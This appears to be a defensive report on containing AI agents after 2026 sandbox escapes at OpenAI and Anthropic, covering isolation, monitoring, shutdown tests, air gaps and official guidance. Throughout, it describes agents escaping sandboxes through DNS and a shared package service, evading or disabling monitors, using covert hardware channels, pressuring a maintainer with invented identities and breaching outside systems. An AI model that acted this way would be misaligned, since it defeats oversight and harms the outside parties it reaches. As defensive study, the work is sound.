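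The company also has to repeat the connection and alarm tests. OpenAI warns in its technical report that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, so these tests should run automatically after every change to the sandbox, the network or the agent's tools. OpenAI says it is adding automatic probes of this kind.

### Monitoring needs a connection of its own

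Logging is the hardest step to place in the order. Without it, testers can't see what the system does during a test run, but the system can escape isolation through the connection that carries the logs.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut many of the connections through which models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, red-teaming agents that the company had told to attack its defences found flaws in almost every one of these services, which gave them limited internet access. These agents had far more help than an ordinary agent would, but operators should still treat a log collector as a possible route to the internet.

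The company can resolve the conflict by treating the log connection as the first connection it makes. Before anyone loads the model, the company adds this connection to its list of paths, closes everything else, and has a tester inside the sandbox try to reach the internet through the log connection.

It can also keep the connection small by recording commands, the model's written reasoning, and network and disk traffic from outside the sandbox. It then needs a sensor inside the sandbox only to record what programs do after a command starts them.

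A collector outside the agent's reach is the best foundation, because the agent can't switch it off. An agent may end a monitoring program without intending to. IT Brief UK reports that a model at OpenAI found many stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. If it had run, it would also have ended any monitor running there under the same permissions. Agents have also interfered with monitors more directly in 2026, according to Reuters reporting relayed in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

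If the company does need a sensor inside, it can send the sensor's records over a one-way link. The strictest kind is a data diode, a hardware device with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No reply can come back through it, so the agent couldn't use it to browse the web or have an exchange like September's with the chatbot. The agent can still leak secrets, for example by writing a password into a log entry. The collector also can't request a lost record again, so the sender has to number its records and staff have to check for gaps. Most operators that rent cloud machines can't install a data diode and have to imitate one with firewall rules, which may have flaws.

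Giving each sandbox its own credentials, with permission only to add records, limits what an agent can do with a stolen login. OpenAI's agents could read sensor credentials in July, so this measure is worthwhile even though it doesn't address flaws in the collector's software.

| Method | What it prevents | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collector outside the sandbox | Stopping the monitor or editing its records | Act in ways that are invisible from outside, or disguise a command |
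| One-way link | Receiving web pages, files or instructions through the log path | Send secrets out in log entries, or flood the collector |
| Separate credential that can only add records | Reading or deleting other runs' logs | Add false entries, or attack the collector's software |

These methods work well together, but they all depend on where the records are stored. If the system that collects the records can reach the internet, an agent that takes over that system can too. If agents can read from it, they can use it as another way to send each other messages. Staff should also read the logs with software that doesn't open links, because opening a link sends a request that the agent wrote.

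With two independent records of the same run, the company can compare them. OpenAI described such a comparison on 29 October as the last of four stages in its monitoring. Simple detectors first scan the model's internal activity and pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest. A second model then reads the recent conversation, an investigating agent can read the whole history, and for sensitive workloads an automated investigation checks the transcript against network logs. The 5% sample is a sensible precaution against behaviour that the detectors don't recognise. It would probably miss a single unusual action, but if an agent misbehaved in 60 separate pieces of traffic, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

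### Setting off the alarms on purpose

Staff can test a canary, such as a planted credential, by using it from inside the sandbox and measuring how long the alert takes to reach a person.

If the network block stops every test connection, the company can't tell whether its monitoring would detect one that got through. With no model loaded, the company should briefly open a route to a single address it owns, make a test connection, and check that the alarm for a successful escape goes off. It should then close the route and confirm that the same connection fails.

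Outside testers may find weaknesses that a company's own tests miss. METR and Redwood Research found several in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

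The company should also test the shutdown. A harmless script can stand in for the agent by starting copies of itself, putting more jobs in the queue and holding a connection open. When someone presses stop, all of this activity should end, the script's credentials should stop working, and nothing should restart. The company should repeat the test with the automatic shutdown disabled, so that staff practise stopping the script by hand. It should also switch off the monitor during a run and check that the run stops, since The Vanguard USA reports that the US agencies' guidance covers monitor outages as well as unwanted behaviour.

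People also need to know when to stop an activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This is a good rule because staff are now expected to pause when they are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued even though responders knew that agents were using the package service to reach other systems.

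Together, the two limits allow up to an hour, compared with the 13 hours that agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. But at 1 gigabit per second, an hour is almost enough to copy a trillion-parameter model rounded to 4 bits per weight. If activity crosses the outer boundary, it is safer for software to block it first and for people to decide afterwards whether to resume it. Anthropic has introduced a system that does this when a model tries to escape or obtains internet access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

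OpenAI did not follow its rule during the escape of 20 September. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it went off, so the run should have ended about two hours sooner.

### Would current monitoring have caught the July attack?

Nobody outside OpenAI has tested its August claim that current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI published its own test, which replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports OpenAI's belief that responders could have stepped in "well before our models were able to access external services".

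These times are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's log. Agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after agents first got online would have come about three days before the breach. OpenAI may be counting from a later event, such as when an agent got online on the night of 9 July after taking over its virtual machine. If so, the alert would have been too late for the Modal customer, because agents had broken into that customer's application that morning.

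The claim about Hugging Face is still plausible, since either starting point leaves more than a day. But an alert is only useful if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received alerts in June and early July too. The 15-minute detection in September is better evidence that the monitors work than the replay is, because nobody had staged that escape, though it was also different and much simpler.

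### How many clean runs are enough?

Once the alarms work, the company can run the coding agent offline and count how often it tries to get out. Suppose the company sees no attempts in 3,000 runs.

If each run independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is one failure in 1,000. At that rate, 141,000 runs, about as many as Anthropic reviewed, would contain about 140 failures.

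Anthropic found break-ins in six of its 141,006 runs, so it can also ask how often a test would miss a problem that rare.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 141,000 runs | Chance of a clean test at Anthropic's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,410 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 141 | 88% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 28% |
| 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 | 3 | 0.2% |

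To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at Anthropic's rate, the company would need about 70,000 runs.

These figures are still too optimistic, because the runs are not independent. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in one evaluation scenario. Suppose the company's 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios with 100 runs each. If a faulty scenario makes every one of its runs fail, the 3,000 runs amount to only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about one scenario in ten. In practice a fault usually affects only some runs, so the right figure lies somewhere between the two bounds.

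Models and configurations also change during testing. If the company replaced the model twice and ran each version 1,000 times, only the last 1,000 runs are direct evidence about the version it plans to connect. The bound then rises to three in 1,000, or about 420 failures in 141,000 runs. A new tool or network rule also weakens the evidence from earlier runs, since it may open a path that didn't exist then.

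A clean run may also contain failures that the monitors missed. If the monitors catch half of all failures, the bound doubles. With 1,000 relevant runs, it would then allow about 850 failures in 141,000. Monitors may catch a smaller share of failures in newer models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

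Finally, the company mustn't keep repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, but it would probably do so at least once in 14 attempts. The company should record every attempt and find the cause of each failure.

For these reasons, a test that finds no problems is only a weak reason to connect an agent, though even one escape attempt is a good reason to keep it isolated.

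### The restarts of 2026

Three organisations stopped their riskiest work after the summer's incidents and later resumed it.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and lifted the pause in a post on 31 August. Besides the system that blocks escapes, it had by then moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and begun using unreleased models to look for flaws in that isolation. The incidents had all happened in outside testers' environments, so Anthropic now requires those testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor continuously and check whether each task is possible. Before a test, the model must search the sandbox for flaws under close human supervision. This search is a clever use of the model, but it should come after the shutdown tests, because the testers are asking the model to find a way out.

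Anthropic resumed before its investigation was complete. This was reasonable for containment, because a network block can work even if no one knows why a model attacked. It was riskier for monitoring, since Anthropic reported only in September that some of its new monitors had missed the Mythos 5 incident.

The British institute, AISI, took longer. It announced on 1 October, about nine weeks after noticing data leaving its systems, that it could resume most of its evaluations. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had promised that before restarting its highest-risk tests it would tighten internet controls, add real-time monitoring, and review how it designs evaluations and their environments. It made all three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and describes them as a first phase. The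 review is valuable because a faulty prompt had contributed to the incident.

OpenAI restarted training twice. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Campus Technology reports that OpenAI then kept its largest planned run on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations. Starting small is a good way to test new safeguards, but it didn't reveal the gap that an agent used on 20 September.

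After that escape, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI fixed the problems its red-teaming agents had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI was right to do this work before resuming, and it was far more careful than in early July, when it repaired the flaw it knew about and resumed within two days. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI as saying that large-scale attacks of this kind are now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

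OpenAI has kept live internet access off and says it will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Campbell points out that the company hasn't described those safeguards. Without a criterion, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI reconnects its models because they have become safer or because it needs the access.

### A plan for one coding agent

The company with the coding agent can avoid this by writing its criteria down in advance. It wants the agent to use an internal package mirror and later to read one live documentation site through a gateway. The numbers below are illustrative.

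| Decision | Go if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model with no network | Every connection and name lookup from inside fails; a canary alert reaches a person within five minutes; both automatic and manual shutdown work within one minute | Fix the fault and repeat all the tests |
| Connect the read-only mirror | 3,000 runs of the current version contain no attempt to get around a block, and the agent reports tasks it can't complete | Stay offline, find the cause and start the count again |
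| Connect the documentation site | Two weeks of logs show only package requests that the tasks needed, and a tester who controls the mirror gets no further | Keep the mirror if the fault is in the gateway; go offline if the agent misused the mirror |
| Keep the connection | Weekly alarm and shutdown tests pass, and the agent stays within its task | Return to the mirror, or go offline if the agent has made unauthorised contact with anyone outside |

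Some events need the same response at every stage. The run pauses if the monitoring fails or if staff can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. A new version of the model goes back offline, and its count resets to zero. After a new tool or network rule is added, the agent must pass the connection and alarm tests again before work continues.

Suppose the agent lacks a package in its 1,840th offline run. If it tries the public registry once, finds it blocked and reports the problem, that is ordinary behaviour, and the company adds the package. If it instead searches the network for other machines and tries a password it found in an old file, the company doesn't connect it yet. The company removes the password, checks why the package was missing and restarts the count of offline runs. It shouldn't excuse the agent on the grounds that the task was impossible, since packages will sometimes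 be missing after the agent is connected too.

Someone without a deadline to meet should make these decisions together with the head of the project. OpenAI's August plan includes deciding who may pause activity after an incident and who approves the restart.

### What the gates cost

Researchers may rightly object that all these checks slow them down. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its new requirements slow model releases. A company where thousands of researchers keep changing their environments could not manually review every change. False alarms also take up staff time. If 1,000 runs each had a 1% chance per day of a severe false alarm, staff would face an average of ten a day and, at 30 minutes each, spend five hours clearing them.

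Some of this disruption lessens with experience. When OpenAI resumed limited internal use of a model after a pause, it started with deliberately conservative controls, then adjusted them to reduce needless interruptions. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since. Fortune reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the August pause.

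Missing checks also slowed research in 2026. OpenAI lost two weeks of some training in August and 11 days in September, and Anthropic's cyber evaluations stopped for more than five weeks. OpenAI also had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Some of this time went into protections that the companies needed anyway.

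The case is strongest for the quickest checks. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox takes seconds and would have revealed that Anthropic's supposedly offline tests were online. Looking up an unlisted domain name would probably have exposed the DNS resolver that OpenAI's agent used in September. Researchers can run both checks automatically before every job with little delay.

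The unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service were much harder to find, and few operators have the resources to attack their own systems on the scale that OpenAI now does. Those who don't should keep their most capable agents in earlier stages for longer, where an agent that exploits an undiscovered flaw can reach less.

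## Can frontier models be developed without the live internet, and would that be enough?

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved work with their most capable models back to the offline stages of access. Anthropic acted on 9 October, after finding that Claude had misused ordinary websites. OpenAI announced its decision on 23 October, after its agents escaped in July and September.

### The two decisions

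Anthropic had already restricted live internet access for some tests. It then extended the restriction to all internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal. The Tribune reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

OpenAI's decision applies to training. Its agents still get browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but use them in what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of stored web pages. They may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised.

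| | Anthropic, 9 October | OpenAI, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Work that loses live access | All internal evaluations | All training of frontier models |
| What replaces it | Offline versions of some evaluations | Indexed and cached web pages |
| Room for exceptions | Training and internal use are under review | OpenAI says "most evaluation" can do without the internet, which leaves some that may need it |
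| Condition for restoring access | Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable | Better safeguards "justify broader internet access" |

Anthropic's condition is slightly more specific, but neither company has published a number its safeguards must reach. Anthropic says its automatic blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases in tests. This is weak evidence, because the company knew about those cases when it updated its web tools. Cases the tools' designers had never seen would make a better test.

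OpenAI's announcement also changed less than it might seem, because at least part of the offline world already existed a month earlier. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI says the agent that got online on 20 September did so by finding a way out of that world.

OpenAI's standard is that it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet. The word "arbitrary" means the standard may not cover more limited access. In September, the agent could only send questions to a chatbot through name lookups, which is much more limited than free use of the web. OpenAI considered this serious enough to pause training, and it should keep treating such access as seriously, because an agent can learn a lot from a chatbot.

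### An air-gapped network for AI

OpenAI's offline world still has connections for services such as logging, so it is not air-gapped. In an air-gapped network, an agent could take over such a service and reach more machines, but none of them would be connected to the outside.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe how a frontier company could build such a network. They wrote this first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants companies to be able to reach the top of RAND's scale by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

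An air gap is an odd choice for a company that sells access to its models over the internet. OpenAI argued in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* that nearly all of society's benefit from model weights comes from using them online. Thiergart and colleagues, however, mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Its best model would be worth more as a researcher inside the company than as a product, so the company could keep it offline.

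Suppose this company asks a model to improve a training method. The model's weights are in a Weight Enclave, an inner part of the network for systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. The model writes an experiment, which runs outside the enclave in a confined machine on the wider air-gapped network. Code can run there without full human review, because reviewing all of it would make research far too slow.

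If the experiment needs data from the web, somebody has to bring it first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic tools there screen it for poisoned training examples, hostile instructions and similar attacks, and quarantine anything they flag. The draft is inconsistent about what happens next. In the overview, all outside data waits for human review, but the detailed rule requires people to review only quarantined data and lets the company check a sample. Only the detailed rule could work for a stored copy of the web, since no staff could read all of it. But that rule depends heavily on the automatic tools, and the draft acknowledges that even the best ones are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

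Data leaves an enclave through a connection whose capacity is physically limited to a level low enough to prevent theft of the weights. Larger transfers go on encrypted storage devices. These can still move a lot of data, since delivering a one-terabyte drive every day matches a 93-megabit-per-second connection running around the clock. The delay is a bigger problem, because computers that train one model together normally exchange updates far more often than once a day. The draft therefore leaves open whether a company could spread training across several sites under this rule. The draft also counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them to train an imitation.

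The company has to begin years ahead because it can't add much of this later. The rooms need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and interlocking doors that stop people from following one another in. Chips need their own protection against a compromised host computer, which the manufacturer has to include before finalising the design. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's main processor for part of this protection. The task force wants companies to do the slow work now, so that they could activate the full security level within six months of deciding to.

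The draft is less complete as a plan for containing agents. It notes that a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but this version has no measures specifically for that threat. It predicts that most defences against spies will also work against models. That is reasonable at the outer boundary, but many AI-written experiments would share a network inside it, and agents at OpenAI used a shared service to build their message board. An air gap would not prevent another message board, though it would keep agents from using one to plan an attack on the outside world over the network.

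### What staying offline costs

A stored copy of the web starts to go out of date immediately. This hardly matters for an agent learning to navigate a menu, but it matters a great deal for tasks involving current software or last week's news. Live sites also log users out, change their layout and reject forms, and a saved page might not reproduce any of this behavior.

Poor copies can also make agents behave worse. The agent that escaped in September began testing its network access after its offline search tool returned unrelated results. Search Engine Journal reports that an unreleased Anthropic research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. A company that disconnects its agents from the internet therefore also has to maintain the replacement, or it will give them more reasons to look for a way back online.

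OpenAI says that securing its research environments has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not put a figure on either. It has also set aside substantial computing power, which it could have used for research, for agents that continuously attack its defences.

Security updates also take longer to reach an isolated network. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left a weeks-old flaw in the server's kernel unpatched. OpenAI could have downloaded the fix directly, but staff on an air-gapped network would first have to bring it in and screen it. In the meantime, outsiders would find it much harder to exploit the flaw, but an agent already inside would have more time to do so.

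The biggest drawback may be the disruption to staff. Steven Adler is doubtful about air gaps for a company acting alone because of the "huge overhead" of moving research groups to data centres "in Iowa or somewhere around the world", as UNN quotes him.

The SL5 draft offers a partial solution to the problem of location. Its air-gapped network can include a remote office, for instance in San Francisco, connected to the data centre by encrypted links. Researchers could stay in the city but would have to work in a hardened room without wireless devices. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state's hackers. That uncertainty matters less for containing an agent, which would have to defeat the encryption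 equipment from the inside without a state's help.

Adler's point about acting alone is harder to answer, because a company that slows its own research may lose ground to competitors whose agents remain connected, and the public would still face the risk from those agents. But isolation protects outsiders from the company's own agents whatever its competitors do. An effective air gap at OpenAI would have kept its agents away from Hugging Face even if every other laboratory had stayed online. Since much of this benefit goes to outsiders, a company that considers only its own interests may spend too little on isolation.

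An air gap could also save time by preventing training pauses. OpenAI's pauses in August and September lasted 25 days in all, about 7% of a year. If an air gap prevented similar pauses, it would save time overall as long as it slowed training by less than 7%. The real threshold is lower because the August pause did not stop all training, and Adler's "huge overhead" suggests a slowdown much greater than that.

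These objections are much weaker against an offline world without a full air gap, because researchers can stay where they are. The security engineer quoted by UNN complained that people who asked why OpenAI couldn't just disconnect its models didn't understand how training works. OpenAI has since removed the live web from frontier training, so this was evidently possible, but removing every indirect connection is much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted live access within two weeks of each other, so neither carries the burden entirely alone, although they restricted different kinds of work.

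### Do tests need the real internet?

Technology companies have studied malware and tested mobile apps in isolated sandboxes for a generation. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that after the incidents of 2026, some specialists began to argue that certain models may need to be tested with controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. One of them, Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, said that to measure what a model can do, testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Irregular ran the tests that were online by mistake, so it has an interest in how people see connected testing, but it also has more experience of such tests than most of its critics.

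OpenAI holds that its models don't need the live internet for training or most evaluation. OpenAI and those who disagree may each be right about different tests, because some measure what a model can do and others measure what it tends to do.

An isolated copy of a server is useful for testing a model's abilities because it can run the same software as a real one and contain the same flaws, but it is less useful when the attack depends on people. In AISI's July test, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, who refused its code. A simulated maintainer might have given in sooner or not replied at all. The live test therefore provided information that a copy might not have, but the maintainer had never agreed to take part. Testers could get much of the same information on a private network, where the model could try to deceive volunteers and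 attack copies of companies' systems with the companies' permission.

A live connection is less useful for testing what a model chooses to do, because the model may still conclude that it is in a simulation. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that in one of the Anthropic tests accidentally connected to the internet, Mythos 5 recognized that the connection was real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later reran the tests with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's behavior changed little.

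An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Testers would give the same model the same tasks against consenting live targets and against offline copies, and compare the results. If the model succeeded in 40% of live runs and 30% of offline ones, about 350 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If the success rates were nearly equal, there would be little reason to test that ability on the internet. If offline tests consistently gave lower rates, Lahav would have a good case for using live targets.

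Comparing rates of rare misbehaviour takes far more runs. To distinguish one harmful action in 1,000 runs from two, testers would need about 23,500 live runs and as many offline ones, even if all the runs were independent. At the higher rate, the live runs would produce about 47 harmful actions, and testers should not expose strangers to that harm. Developers can instead check whether the models that do best in offline tests also behave best in monitored real use. OpenAI has found that they tend to.

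Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, told Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". That describes the summer of 2026 well, but it is a reason to check connections more carefully rather than open more of them.

### Would isolation be enough?

Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that this method "won't work". He quotes someone who tried it with GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more software to attack. Removing such features helps, but OpenAI's red-teaming agents also escaped from virtual machines that the company had hardened. Operators should therefore expect some agents to escape the sandbox, and should make sure that the surrounding network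 has no route to the internet.

OpenAI's agents could also exchange data through processor hardware that their virtual machines shared, without using a network. This channel reaches only as far as the shared hardware, so it does not put an agent online, but it means that cutting every network connection won't guarantee that agents work independently. According to Campbell, OpenAI has added monitoring checks for models trying to collaborate. Running sensitive jobs on separate processors would remove the shared hardware. The SL5 draft suggests that advanced models might also be able to send signals through a computer's electromagnetic emissions, which is one reason it requires shielded racks for machines that handle the weights.

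Green is more concerned about agents that the public already uses. He points out that OpenAI's sandboxed agents influenced one another through notes in a shared package cache. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green asks the reader to imagine personal assistants doing the same through email, Slack or shared documents. He argues that this arrangement has both parts of a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself): a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment group that models will spread such instructions, though he says nobody has seen an attack like this outside research.

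Even with both parts, a worm spreads widely only if each compromised agent compromises, on average, more than one other. Suppose each compromised agent sends the message to 20 others, and 3% of them obey it and pass it on. The average is then 0.6, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches only about 2.5 agents before it dies out. If 10% obey, the average is 2, and the number of newly compromised agents doubles at every step until few are left to reach. Limiting each agent to eight contacts would then lower the average to 0.8, and the worm would die out.

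OpenAI's incident doesn't show which of these percentages is realistic, because its agents were working on similar tasks and the notes offered help they wanted. Personal assistants work for different people, run on different models and often have filters against hostile messages. But an attacker can test hundreds of versions of a message and send the one that works best. Green is right that the danger exists, but he doesn't show that a worm would get past ordinary defences.

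His argument also applies much less to training than to products. A training run doesn't need email or a shared folder that every agent can write to, so the developer can remove the channel that a worm would use. But a personal assistant that can't read messages from other people is of little use to its owner. Isolation can therefore provide most of the protection the internet needs from a model in training, but not from a released assistant.

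Once an agent has to be connected, the operator also needs to control what it may do where it is connected. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on. Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped it from changing a stranger's booking. CoSAI wants operators to tie each permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition, and to prevent agents from passing on more authority than they have when they delegate a job. Permissions this specific could have let Claude read the Philadelphia police's page about a murder but not submit the tip form.

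Released products connect to the internet by design. OpenAI trains models for agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps for their owners. AI systems are also getting more access inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It adds that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the damage that one failure could do keeps growing. If the chance of a failure halved while the possible damage tripled, the expected harm would still rise by half.

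Researchers also leave an air-gapped building with ideas they got from a model, and the company may eventually ship code that the model wrote. A network block doesn't check that code for hidden flaws, so the company has to review it as carefully as software from a supplier it doesn't trust.

A model can also keep behavior it learned offline after it is connected to the internet. OpenAI's July research model came from training that rewarded an agent for taking over the machine behind a mock social media site. Nobody outside was harmed, but a model that learns this offline may try the same thing on a customer's website. The Tribune reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools. The company is also extending its alignment training, which had concentrated on coding, to web search and computer use.

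## What do official rules ask for, and who can check?

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on their own to take models offline in October 2026, and each will decide when its safeguards are good enough to reconnect them. The most detailed official advice on isolating agents is voluntary. Binding laws deal mostly with the theft of model weights and with what companies must publish, and they give outsiders few ways to check whether a sandbox is closed.

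### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order directed federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

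The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so an operator following this advice can't count on an agent overlooking a mistake.

For networks, the agencies recommend a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway. The allowlist alone would not have ruled out OpenAI's design before July, which already limited each sandbox to one or two services. The agencies also ask operators to map and restrict unauthorised communication across internal and external systems, along with any way for an agent to leave behind something that persists after its run. This recommendation comes closer to the real weakness, because following it would have required OpenAI to work out what agents could do through the package service.

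The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, and want agents to communicate only through intended channels. Single-use infrastructure helps much less if different runs still share some services, as they did with OpenAI's package service. Creating a new package service for every run would be expensive, though, and making the shared one read-only gives much of the same protection.

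The agencies want both people and AI systems to attack an operator's controls before the operator relies on them. They say AI systems should do this only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. An agent told to look for a way out may find one, so the test environment has to be safe even if the agent succeeds. OpenAI's autumn tests, on isolated copies of its research systems, seem to meet this condition. The agencies leave AI attacks on controls around critical systems to future work.

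The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package service on 6 July are an example. An operator that treated near-misses as seriously as the agencies suggest would have investigated these attempts that day, before a later attempt succeeded on 8 July.

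### Restarting after an incident

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want operators to rebuild from verified copies of the weights, software and settings before agents run again. Operators should then confirm that the monitors, logging, allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. However, a replay tests only the attack that already happened, and OpenAI's agents found a different route in September from the one they had used in July.

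Someone also has to record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. The Vanguard USA reports that training, evaluation or deployment should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. Large laboratories need this flexibility, but an assessment goes out of date as soon as someone adds a service it didn't cover.

If the incident happened during training, the agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises a model every time a monitor catches it looking for a way out, the model may learn to stop looking or to look in ways that the monitor misses.

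The agencies recommend that investigators have people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check the findings. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts of Claude's own runs, so another developer's model might have noticed things that Claude is prone to miss. Laboratories will be reluctant to use a competitor's model, because they could have to show it confidential transcripts. An outside evaluator could avoid that problem by running a downloadable model on its own machines.

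### What about the people on the other end?

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote for laboratories and neglected the organisations that the laboratories' agents reach. Between July and October, four laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and the article's own tally exceeds 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by Gemini.

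The agencies tell laboratories to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent used those systems only to reach its final target. They also ask laboratories to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But a victim can use such a channel only if it knows whose agent was responsible. OpenAI worked out that the agents in the July intrusion were its own four days after Hugging Face announced it.

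A stronger, more technical complaint concerns what to monitor. The agencies list four layers: the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. The TechRadar article proposes adding identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. The July incident supports the addition, because the alert that finally exposed the agents inside OpenAI concerned unusual use of identities linked to the package service.

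Organisations that merely use agents have separate guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published in May 2026. According to Executive Gov, it covers five kinds of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The NSA encourages these organisations, including those in the defence sector, to adopt the guidance's mitigations. Neither document offers much to a small website owner who has no agents but becomes a target anyway.

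### Binding law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the European market, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Adequate" is vague, and most of the detail is in a July 2025 code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It keeps a register of where it stores unreleased weights, encrypts the weights, and limits who and what can read them. The code also counts the model as a possible insider, so signatories are supposed to use sandboxes to make it harder for a model to copy out its own weights. The sandboxing provision is about weights getting out and would do less to stop an agent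 from breaking into somebody else's server. Signatories don't have to protect a model in any of these ways if it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

The Act applies to models that a company puts on the market, so it is unclear how far it covers internal deployment. For a model that its developer never meant to release, such as OpenAI's July research model, the answer may depend on whether it counts as a version of a model that is on sale.

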